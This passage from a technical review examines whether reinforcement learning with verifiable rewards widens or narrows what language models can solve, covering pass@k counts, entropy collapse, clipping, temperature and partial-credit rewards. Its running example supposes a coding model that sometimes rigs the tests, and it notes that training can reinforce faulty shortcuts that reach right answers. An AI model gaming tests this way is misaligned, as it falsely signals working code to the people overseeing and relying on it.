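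| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
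| Kangheng-OVR-7B (vision) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each try, 8,192 tries will include at least one success about 63% of the time, so two tests of the same model would disagree on that question nearly half the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain the gap between Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 16 gains and 23 losses, but the gap between ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses is far too large.

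The two ProRL models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, come from an unusually long training run intended to expand reasoning. The run included puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, and accuracy on some of these rose sharply. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL's single-attempt accuracy was 96%, against 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. A small sample can make the base model appear to lack a skill it has. On a set of dice problems, it solved none with four attempts per problem and 2% with eight. It solved all of them with 8,192 attempts per problem, while ProRL did so with 32.

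On other puzzles, the trained model soon stopped improving with more attempts. In a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with anywhere from two to 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% with one attempt to 40% with 1,024.

Gains in coverage can also disappear with further training. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail. The model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 73% and then fell to 67%. On a larger set of olympiad problems, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300.

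Wu and colleagues tested whether a small model loses coverage simply because it specializes in math. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given solutions, and another on the same data with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. With 256 samples per question, the fine-tuned copy didn't lose coverage on any of six benchmarks, while the DAPO copy lost coverage on four and gained one or two questions on each of the other two. On Minerva, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO was still better on a single attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. Training this model on this data therefore doesn't inevitably narrow the range of questions it can solve. But the two methods differ in more than who wrote the solutions, since fine-tuning also gives the model full worked solutions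 to problems it cannot solve.

Wu and colleagues also measured token entropy, which is the uncertainty in the model's choice of each next token, and answer entropy, which measures how evenly its final answers are spread over 32 attempts at a question. In ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-Qwen-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. A model can vary its wording and the order of its steps while reaching the same answer almost every time. Some of the fall in answer entropy reflects improvement, since accuracy rose in both models and correct attempts share the same answer. But a developer who monitors only token entropy could believe that the model is still exploring when nearly all its rollouts reach the same answer.

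### Longer training and stricter scoring

ProRL presents its results as evidence of expanded reasoning. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ProRL argues that earlier experiments stuck to a single domain, such as math, and stopped before real exploration could begin. To sustain a long training run, the ProRL recipe combines GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference policy, so that the penalty does not keep the model near its starting point. ProRL reports new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

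Wu and colleagues' own data partly support ProRL. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On graph-coloring puzzles with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt, while the base model solved none in two attempts but reached 90% by 4,096. Results on boxnet, a planning puzzle, are stronger evidence for ProRL because the trained model's lead grew from 11 percentage points at 1,024 attempts to 15 at 16,384, where it solved 49% and the base model solved 34%.

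Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Base-model answers on boxnet often broke the required format, and the evaluators had to clean them up before scoring. Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining gains may come from training the model to combine skills it already partly has, or to put its answers in a form the checker accepts.

Wen and colleagues object to pass@k itself because it credits any attempt that ends in the right answer, even if the reasoning was wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Their stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written out before it) are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each one several times, then manually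 reviewed its verdicts on some of the hardest problems.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found sound solutions. Minerva showed no benefit.

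How could a reward that checks only the answer improve the reasoning? Wen and colleagues prove that it does on one main assumption: sound reasoning leads to a right answer with a higher probability, α, than faulty reasoning does, β. Let s be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is then

(1 − s)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning, and −s(α − β) / σ for faulty reasoning

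With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and s = 0.1, these come to about +1.42 and −0.16, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The result requires a mixed group, and it only helps reasoning that the policy already samples. The paper also acknowledges that the assumption can fail. When a faulty shortcut reaches the right answer more reliably than sound reasoning does, training reinforces the shortcut.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest questions each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 of these questions, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6, but this sample is too small to rule out much guessing at high k. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, which is stronger evidence against Wen and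 colleagues because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On one version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 10 problems and lost 21.

Faulty reasoning therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' recovery in competition math. A lead over the base model on CoT-pass@k also doesn't show that the base model lacks sound solutions, because it may just produce them less often.

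### Tasks with many steps

Yue and colleagues suspected that training over several turns of interaction might achieve what training on single answers had not. Three 2026 papers on agents (models that use tools and respond to the results) give this some support.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on 200 questions that require searching a small set of documents. Each version had 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. On 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the trained model solved five that the base model did not and failed one that the base model solved. The counts were the same on 100 questions whose two searches are independent. On math problems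 without tools, the trained model gained three and lost three.

These numbers are small. Six fair coin tosses split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on 200 expert demonstrations did worse here, losing seven of the sequential questions and gaining three. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse in math, where fine-tuning had a far larger data set, so neither method is better in general.

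*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that improved at every number of attempts tested. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. In another version of the agent, 37.2% of the prompts that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts became solvable at least some of the time, although the developers had removed those prompts from the training data. The base model would have solved some of these prompts with more attempts, since a model that solves a prompt 5% of the time fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time and will more often than not succeed at least once in the next 16. The training was also off-policy, and 16 attempts is far below the number at which many base models caught up with their trained versions in math.

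*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on why agents might differ. On four interactive benchmarks, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual moves were no better. In the same situation, a trained 4-billion-parameter model chose the better action in only 47% of cases on a programming task and 43% on a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a wrong move, the trained model chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time and went on to finish the programming task in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the base model.

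If any single error is fatal, a model that errs often will almost never complete a 20-step task. If the model can recover from errors, many more sequences of steps succeed, and their combined probability can rise a great deal without any single step becoming unusual. The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions roughly the same probability as its own. But over complete successful runs, the trained model's log-probability was on average about 228 higher than the base model's, which corresponds to a probability ratio of around 10⁹⁹. That ratio overstates the gap in ability because it compares the probabilities of the exact text of particular runs, and the base model could succeed in other ways.

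The trained agents' advantage also depended on having enough turns to recover. With eight attempts but a tight limit on turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks they fell behind.

### Rare successes that look impossible

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes nearly every problem with an answer short enough to write, since models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero. Their experiment, however, measures success within 64 attempts. It can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, because by the rule of three, even 8,192 attempts without a success would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

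Sampling settings also make it harder to tell whether a trained model can no longer solve a question. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs any other token cannot appear. A model that has become more certain of its choices keeps fewer tokens, so the model may still give some probability to solutions for some of the "lost" questions, even though top-p sampling excludes them. Yue and colleagues partly tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

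Training results show that many correct answers that seem never to be sampled are only rare. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recall facts without written reasoning, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on facts not used in training. They then repeated the training with only the questions that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. These questions made up about 18% of the data but produced about 83% of the full improvement, although by the simplest reading of the theory they should have produced none. Some correct answers appeared over many rollouts, and training amplified them.

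Training still helped less when the base model rarely produced the correct answer. Among test questions that the base model initially got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those the base model had answered correctly in at least 65 of 128 samples, 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, and 6% to 13% of those with none. On SimpleQA, where the base models scored 4% to 5%, training brought no meaningful improvement. With 256 samples, the base models could usually produce the facts that training had made more likely, so the gains were mostly sharpening. The difference between sharpening and new ability may matter little in practice to someone who needs the right answer on the first attempt.

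Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in math. They labeled training questions as hard if Qwen2.5-32B failed all 64 attempts. The share of correct answers on those questions rose during DAPO training, although more slowly than on easier ones.

### Recipes, starting points and scale

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the data, the reward, the algorithm and the length of training. Wu and colleagues note that finding which of these causes gains or losses would take experiments that change one at a time. Yue and colleagues ran a few such experiments. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, and increasing the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 raised pass@128 slightly. The run with 32 rollouts was shorter, which may account for some of its higher pass@128.

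The choice of objective can also matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-4B-Base trained for 1,000 steps with either GRPO or a modified objective. The version trained with the modified objective solved every test problem that the base model or the GRPO version solved, plus three that neither solved.

A finding that RLVR narrows coverage may depend on the model's earlier training. Many "base" models in these comparisons had already been through supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, which may have changed their coverage before RLVR began. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without prior fine-tuning, starting from the same partly pretrained model. Pass@1 on GSM8K rose in both cases, but pass@32 fell when fine-tuning came first and rose when reinforcement learning directly followed pretraining.

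It is unknown whether any of this holds for the strongest models. Wu and colleagues' counts cover models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the high-k comparisons by Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues cover models of up to 32 billion. Yang and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters. At that size, accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, but either sharpening or new ability could explain the increase.

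Stronger models also make the test harder to run. The base version of AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved 499 of 500 problems on MATH-500 with enough attempts, so RLVR could add at most one problem there but could lose many. Outside researchers also need a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release for their leading systems. Extrapolating from small models is difficult because the results don't point in a clear direction. Longer training narrowed coverage in math, while longer tasks seemed to give training more room to widen it, and developers of frontier models have increased the length of both.

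## Experiments that make the model sample more widely

Many of the trained models in those comparisons gave less varied answers than their base models. Less varied sampling also leaves later training with less to reward, so researchers have tried many ways to keep rollouts varied. Several of these methods preserve answers that a model already gives occasionally, but there is much less evidence that they can find answers it almost never gives.

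### How entropy collapses

The usual measure of variety is entropy. At one position in a response, it is

H = −Σ π(v) · ln π(v)

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice between tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in this number during training.

Suppose the coding model has two honest ways to fix a bug. It patches the faulty function 60% of the time and rewrites it 40% of the time. A patch works for most of the bugs in training, but a few need a rewrite. Each update makes patching more likely, even on the bugs that need a rewrite if the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart. The next batch then contains more patches, so more of the reward goes to patching. Once the model patches 99.9% of the time, its eight attempts at a bug are almost always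 all patches. On a bug that needs a rewrite, the chance of a mixed group has fallen from 98% to 0.8%, so GRPO gets almost no signal on the bugs the model still gets wrong.

Variety can shrink even if patching and rewriting both always work. Suppose the model patches half the time, rewrites a quarter of the time and rigs the tests the rest of the time. Because patching is twice as common as rewriting, the exact gradient raises its logit twice as much, and its lead over rewriting grows.

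*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how training changes entropy token by token. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding a surprising one raises it, while penalties do the reverse. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and most tokens in a successful rollout are likely because the policy chose them, so entropy usually falls. Surprising tokens become rarer in the next batch, which speeds up the fall.

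The same rule applies to whole responses. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that entropy falls when likely responses succeed and unlikely ones fail, and rises in the opposite case. Entropy collapse is therefore mainly a problem for a model that is already often right. If the coding model almost always rigs the tests, rewarding a rare honest repair would at first increase entropy.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Performance R closely followed the curve

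R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no higher than b − a, so the curve implies a ceiling that developers could estimate in advance.

But Cui and colleagues fitted this curve to runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, so it doesn't show that keeping entropy high would improve performance. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model's answers vary less as it assigns more probability to the right one.

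In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that losing variety hurts later learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition math and then on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A model trained with GRPO in the first stage did poorly in the second, while models trained with methods that preserve entropy kept learning. They saw the same pattern when they reversed the order.

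### Clipping limits and rounding errors

GRPO's clipping rule contributes to the loss of variety. With the usual limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012 before clipping sets its gradient to zero. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which it can't reach because probabilities stop at 1. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

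DAPO's clip-higher raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. A token that started at a probability of 0.01 and grew by the maximum in every batch would reach 0.5 in about 16 batches instead of 22. The change helps only if the policy samples the token.

Clip-higher kept entropy up in DAPO's runs but directly improved accuracy only slightly. When the developers added their changes to GRPO one at a time, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 36% to 38% with clip-higher. The biggest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing prompts whose rollouts all passed or all failed. That change makes training more efficient partly by dropping prompts on which the model never succeeds.

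The lower limit stops an update from reducing an unsuccessful token's probability too much. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this limit increases entropy, whereas the upper limit decreases it. DAPO's developers kept the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let the probabilities of rare tokens fall to zero.

The number format used in training can also affect how widely the model samples. GRPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Software computes this ratio by subtracting the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiating the result. Many training systems first round the logarithms to BF16, a coarse 16-bit format. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the ratio too large on average. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the logarithm multiply the ratio by 1.105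 and 0.905, which average 1.005. The upper limit therefore takes effect too early and the lower one too late, the opposite of DAPO's intended effect.

When Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding step and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Some earlier reports of entropy collapse may therefore describe a numerical fault rather than a property of the algorithm. But the choice of algorithm also matters, because GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, while a strictly on-policy method that takes one large step per batch lost considerably less. With the numerical fixes, this simpler method also had the paper's best AppWorld scores.

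Clip-higher has little effect in strictly on-policy training because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the new and old probabilities are nearly the same, so updates rarely reach either clipping limit. In other runs it can be too weak or too strong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes successive versions of a search agent whose entropy first collapsed and then, after changes, exploded. Clip-higher alone did not fix the problem.

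A more selective approach restrains only the tokens that reduce entropy most, which are high-probability tokens with large advantages. Cui and colleagues tested two versions, one that blocks updates from some of these tokens and one that applies a KL penalty to them. Their methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the larger model gained about 15 points.

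### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the most direct control over randomness. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. But it does this at every position, including those where the most likely token was already right.

Suppose a good response needs three unlikely tokens with a probability of 0.01 each and 200 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.999 each. Suppose also that every choice is between two tokens and that any wrong choice ruins the response. Doubling the temperature raises the probability of each unlikely token from 0.01 to about 0.091, so all three together become about 760 times as likely. But it also lowers the probability of each ordinary token from 0.999 to about 0.969, which over 200 tokens cancels nearly all of the gain.

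| Temperature | Chance of the three unlikely tokens | Chance of the whole response with 200 ordinary tokens | Chance of the whole response with 500 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89 times higher | 15 times higher | About the same |
| 2 | 760 times higher | 1.8 times higher | 4,600 times lower |

A smaller temperature increase works better here, but even the 15-fold gain only raises the response's probability from about one in 1.2 million to one in 80,000. Real responses are easier to sample in that many ordinary words have harmless substitutes. But a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and a high temperature gives more probability to all the irrelevant ones.

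Moderate temperatures also work better in experiments. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares training at 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. At 0.6, entropy started at only about 0.15 and the model explored too little. At 1.0, rewards were low at first, then entropy fell and learning suffered. Its rule of thumb is to pick a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) says that the best temperature can change during training, and proposes sampling each prompt at several temperatures at once.

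A higher temperature doesn't prevent entropy collapse either. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) trained with GRPO at different temperatures and separated the effects of successful and failed rollouts. At high temperatures, learning from successes raised entropy, but learning from failures made it collapse faster. This fits the token-level analysis, since sampling at a high temperature produces failures with many unlikely tokens, and penalizing those tokens concentrates probability on the likely ones. The resulting method uses only the successes from temperature-adjusted sampling to keep entropy up.

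### More rollouts and best-of-n selection

More rollouts per prompt should reveal more of what the policy can do, but the benefit can level off quickly. In *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), results with ordinary sampling stopped improving at eight rollouts per prompt. Results kept improving up to 12 rollouts with a method that deliberately branches into different continuations and prunes those that turn out alike.

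Group size also affects which correct answers survive. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N rollouts produces an update but misses a rare kind of correct answer. If all correct answers have a total probability of μ and the rare kind has a probability of τ, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the probability that a group produces an update that rewards only the common answers is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. It is lower for groups of two because they often produce no update, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare answer. Eight is a common group size.

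The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes and averaged its scores over six math benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 was lowest with a group size of eight, consistent with the formula. The match is only qualitative, because the formula describes a single prompt at a single moment. Larger groups raised pass@256 by about as much as GRPO had lowered it at size eight, but not above the base model's level.

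Best-of-n selection is another way to use extra samples. The developer draws n responses, scores them and keeps the best one, either to show to a user or to train on. This is very effective when good responses are merely uncommon. With a success rate of 1%, the best of 256 attempts is a success 92% of the time. With a success rate of one in a million, the best of 1,000 is a success only 0.1% of the time, because the developer usually has only failures to choose from. The developer would need about 693,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

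### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds H, multiplied by some constant, to the training objective.

The bonus does surprisingly little for very rare tokens. Luo and colleagues show that it pushes the logit of a token with probability π by

π · (−ln π − H)

At an entropy of 1, the push on a token with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.036. For a token with a probability of one in a million, it is about 0.000013, or 2,800 times smaller. The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so a useful token and a senseless one with the same probability get the same push.

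Experiments suggest that this lack of selectivity matters. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with an entropy bonus collapsed even faster than one trained with plain GRPO. GRPO had suppressed unlikely but useful words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The bonus made the model use out-of-place words such as "cost" and "fine" more often in math solutions, without bringing back the useful ones.

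Their alternative protects unlikely tokens from penalties if they seem plausible in context. A token qualifies if its probability is among the lowest 1% or so in the batch but at least 2% of that of the most likely token at the same position. When such a token appears in a failed rollout, a KL term limits how far its probability can fall. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 60.2% on five math benchmarks, 2.7 points above the next-best method. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably with it for 3,000 steps. The method does not protect the rarest tokens, which it treats as noise.

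Entropy bonuses sometimes work. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a tuned bonus raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.5% at a group size of eight, and pass@1 rose slightly. A fixed bonus can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another, so Petrenko and colleagues adjust the pressure on entropy as it moves above or below its starting level.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, intervene only when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. They return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a larger bonus and a lower learning rate. Their agent, which searches the web and inspects images, improved after the restart. However, the resumed run also allowed more tool calls, so it is hard to tell how much the bonus contributed.

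### Extra weight for rare successes

A trainer can also leave sampling alone and learn more from the rare successes that do appear. Plyusov and colleagues multiply every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of successes)^γ

With γ = 0.5, a group of eight samples with one success keeps 94% of its usual weight, and one with seven successes keeps 35%. Prompts the model already handles well therefore have less influence on the update.

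At a group size of eight, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on math from 64.1% to 70.3% and its pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. It matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO with 32 rollouts, four times as many. Average pass@256 on math rose in all nine comparisons across three models and three training algorithms.

Much of that gain may come from changing the model less. Plyusov and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate, chosen to match how much reweighting shrinks the advantages on average. This raised pass@256 to 69.2%, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 from reweighting, though pass@1 was a little lower. The reweighted GRPO model only got back to the base model's 70.5%. Another algorithm, CISPO, exceeded the base model, reaching 73.2% without reweighting and 76.8% with it.

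When entropy drops below a target, STARE increases the advantage of the most surprising tokens in successful rollouts. Luo and colleagues calculate that a small increase is enough to make entropy rise instead of fall. Their 7-billion-parameter models trained stably for more than 5,000 steps, and accuracy on AIME was 4% to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods.

All of these methods multiply a signal that already exists, so they do nothing for an all-fail group.

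### Training for pass@k

Ordinary training maximizes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Several methods instead maximize the chance that at least one of k attempts does, so the policy has less to gain from repeating an answer it already gets right. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k shows how this changes the gradient for a prompt:

∇pass@k = k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

With k = 8, the multiplier is about 8 when p is close to zero and about 0.06 when p is 0.5. This shifts the training weight from prompts the model often solves to those it rarely solves. But if p is one in a million, the expected gradient is still tiny after being multiplied by eight, and the model still has to sample a success for the trainer to estimate it.

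Shifting effort toward the hardest prompts in this way may also lower the average chance of success on a single attempt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the pass@k gradient can point against the pass@1 gradient when prompts share weights.

Training for many values of k at once can improve pass@k more than training for a single value, even at that value. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests a modified objective that combines pass@k over many values of k against a method that trains directly for one. The combined objective did better at every k tested, including k = 16 when the other method was trained for pass@16.

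### Tests on problems the model almost never solves

Most of these experiments train the model on many problems that it can already solve sometimes. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) instead used math problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They trained the model on these problems with several forms of exploration.

- **Entropy bonus.** The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose out of control early on, and the model did not recover.
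- **Higher clipping limit.** This also raised entropy without making noticeably more problems solvable. The researchers' explanation is that one or a few updates can't teach the model a whole improbable solution. They mostly make it less sure of its usual choices and more likely to use words such as "wait" and "maybe".
- **Pass@k training.** Results got worse as k increased. The method gives failed rollouts some credit whenever their group contains a success. With k = 4 and one success among eight rollouts, each failure gets 43% as much credit as the success. With k = 8, all eight get the same credit, so there is no contrast left.
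- **Easier problems.** Adding problems that the model solved about 30% or 60% of the time sped up early progress on the hard ones, but that progress soon stalled at a lower level than training on the hard problems alone had reached.

Ordinary training on the hard problems did work to some extent:

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
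| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

The untrained model's 0.6% success rate shows that many of the "unsolvable" problems were solvable, but only rarely. A problem with that success rate would go unsolved in 128 attempts nearly half the time. The tests therefore show that the usual ways of widening exploration did no better than plain training, even though there were some successes to find. They don't show that on-policy training can't make progress on such problems.

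*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports a worse result for ordinary GRPO, which produced little to no improvement on problems that a model had failed 64 times. The two sets of "hard" problems may differ greatly in how often a model succeeds on them.

The POPE results come from one small model and one kind of task. The higher clipping limit was sensitive to its setting, so a better-tuned version might help more. Adding easy problems clearly helped on AIME, which is closer in difficulty to those easy problems. Hard problems then made up a smaller share of training, which may explain part of the decline on them.

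### Why easy problems can hold back hard ones

Qu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of mixing easy and hard problems. They trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or alongside one easy problem. They chose an easy problem whose wording was either very similar to the hard problem's or very different from it. Before training, the model solved these two easy problems at similar rates.

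When the model trained only on the hard problem, it received no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then it learned quickly. When the dissimilar easy problem was added, the model mastered that problem first and took much longer to learn the hard one. The similar problem interfered less, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped overall. It reports a slight speed-up in one place and slower learning than with the hard problem alone in another.

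This slowdown is an example of ray interference, a cause of plateaus in reinforcement learning that Schaul and colleagues named in 2019. The expected push, proportional to p(1 − p), is 0.21 for a problem solved 30% of the time and 0.001 for one solved once in a thousand tries, so at first the easy problem determines almost the whole update. Because the model uses the same weights for both problems, the first success on the hard problem can become even less likely if training on the easy one reinforces habits that don't help with the hard one.

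Easy problems helped in the earlier experiments that used a large pool of math problems or tasks that gradually got longer. The POPE mixtures had a large gap in difficulty, pairing problems the model solved at least 30% of the time with problems it almost never solved. Easy problems probably help only if solving them takes enough of the same skills as the hard problem, and the two-problem experiment is too small to show how much is enough.

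Without such help, learning depends on how long the model takes to produce its first success. Keeping entropy up can stop that wait from growing. But if the coding model makes an honest repair once in a million tries, even the 15-fold gain in the temperature example would leave an average wait of more than 8,000 groups of eight tries. To shorten the wait much further, the trainer needs information about which failures came closer to success, or help from outside the model's own samples.

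## Experiments that give partial credit

A pass-or-fail reward gives a near miss the same score as an attempt that is far off. Suppose the coding model makes eight attempts at a bug, and a trainer checks each one against 12 hidden tests that the model cannot edit. No attempt passes all 12, but one passes eight, another passes five and the other six each pass three. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages are zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO gives the best attempt +2.44, the second-best +0.67 and the rest −0.52, so the policy moves toward the attempts that came closest.

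Over many batches, partial credit can lead to a success that the policy has not yet sampled. Suppose a full repair has to clear four obstacles in order, and the model has a 1 in 30 chance of clearing each. It clears all four once in 810,000 tries, on average. But 24% of groups of eight contain an attempt that clears the first obstacle, and if that attempt earns extra credit, training can make clearing the first obstacle routine. The second obstacle then takes about 30 tries to clear, and the same process can repeat for the rest.

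Recent training recipes use partial credit for this reason. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a program that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains models to solve planning and logistics problems by writing code, sorts failures into tiers. Code that runs but gives a wrong answer scores 0, infeasible models or missing code score −0.1, and basic syntax errors score −0.15. If every attempt in a group fails in the same tier, the advantages are zero again.

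### The DELTA study

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested partial credit on tasks that a model seemed unable to solve at all. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots that carry strips of colored tape. A program is a network of nodes. A "puller" removes the color at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that color, and a "painter" adds a color to the end. The researchers invented both the text syntax and the tasks, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining.

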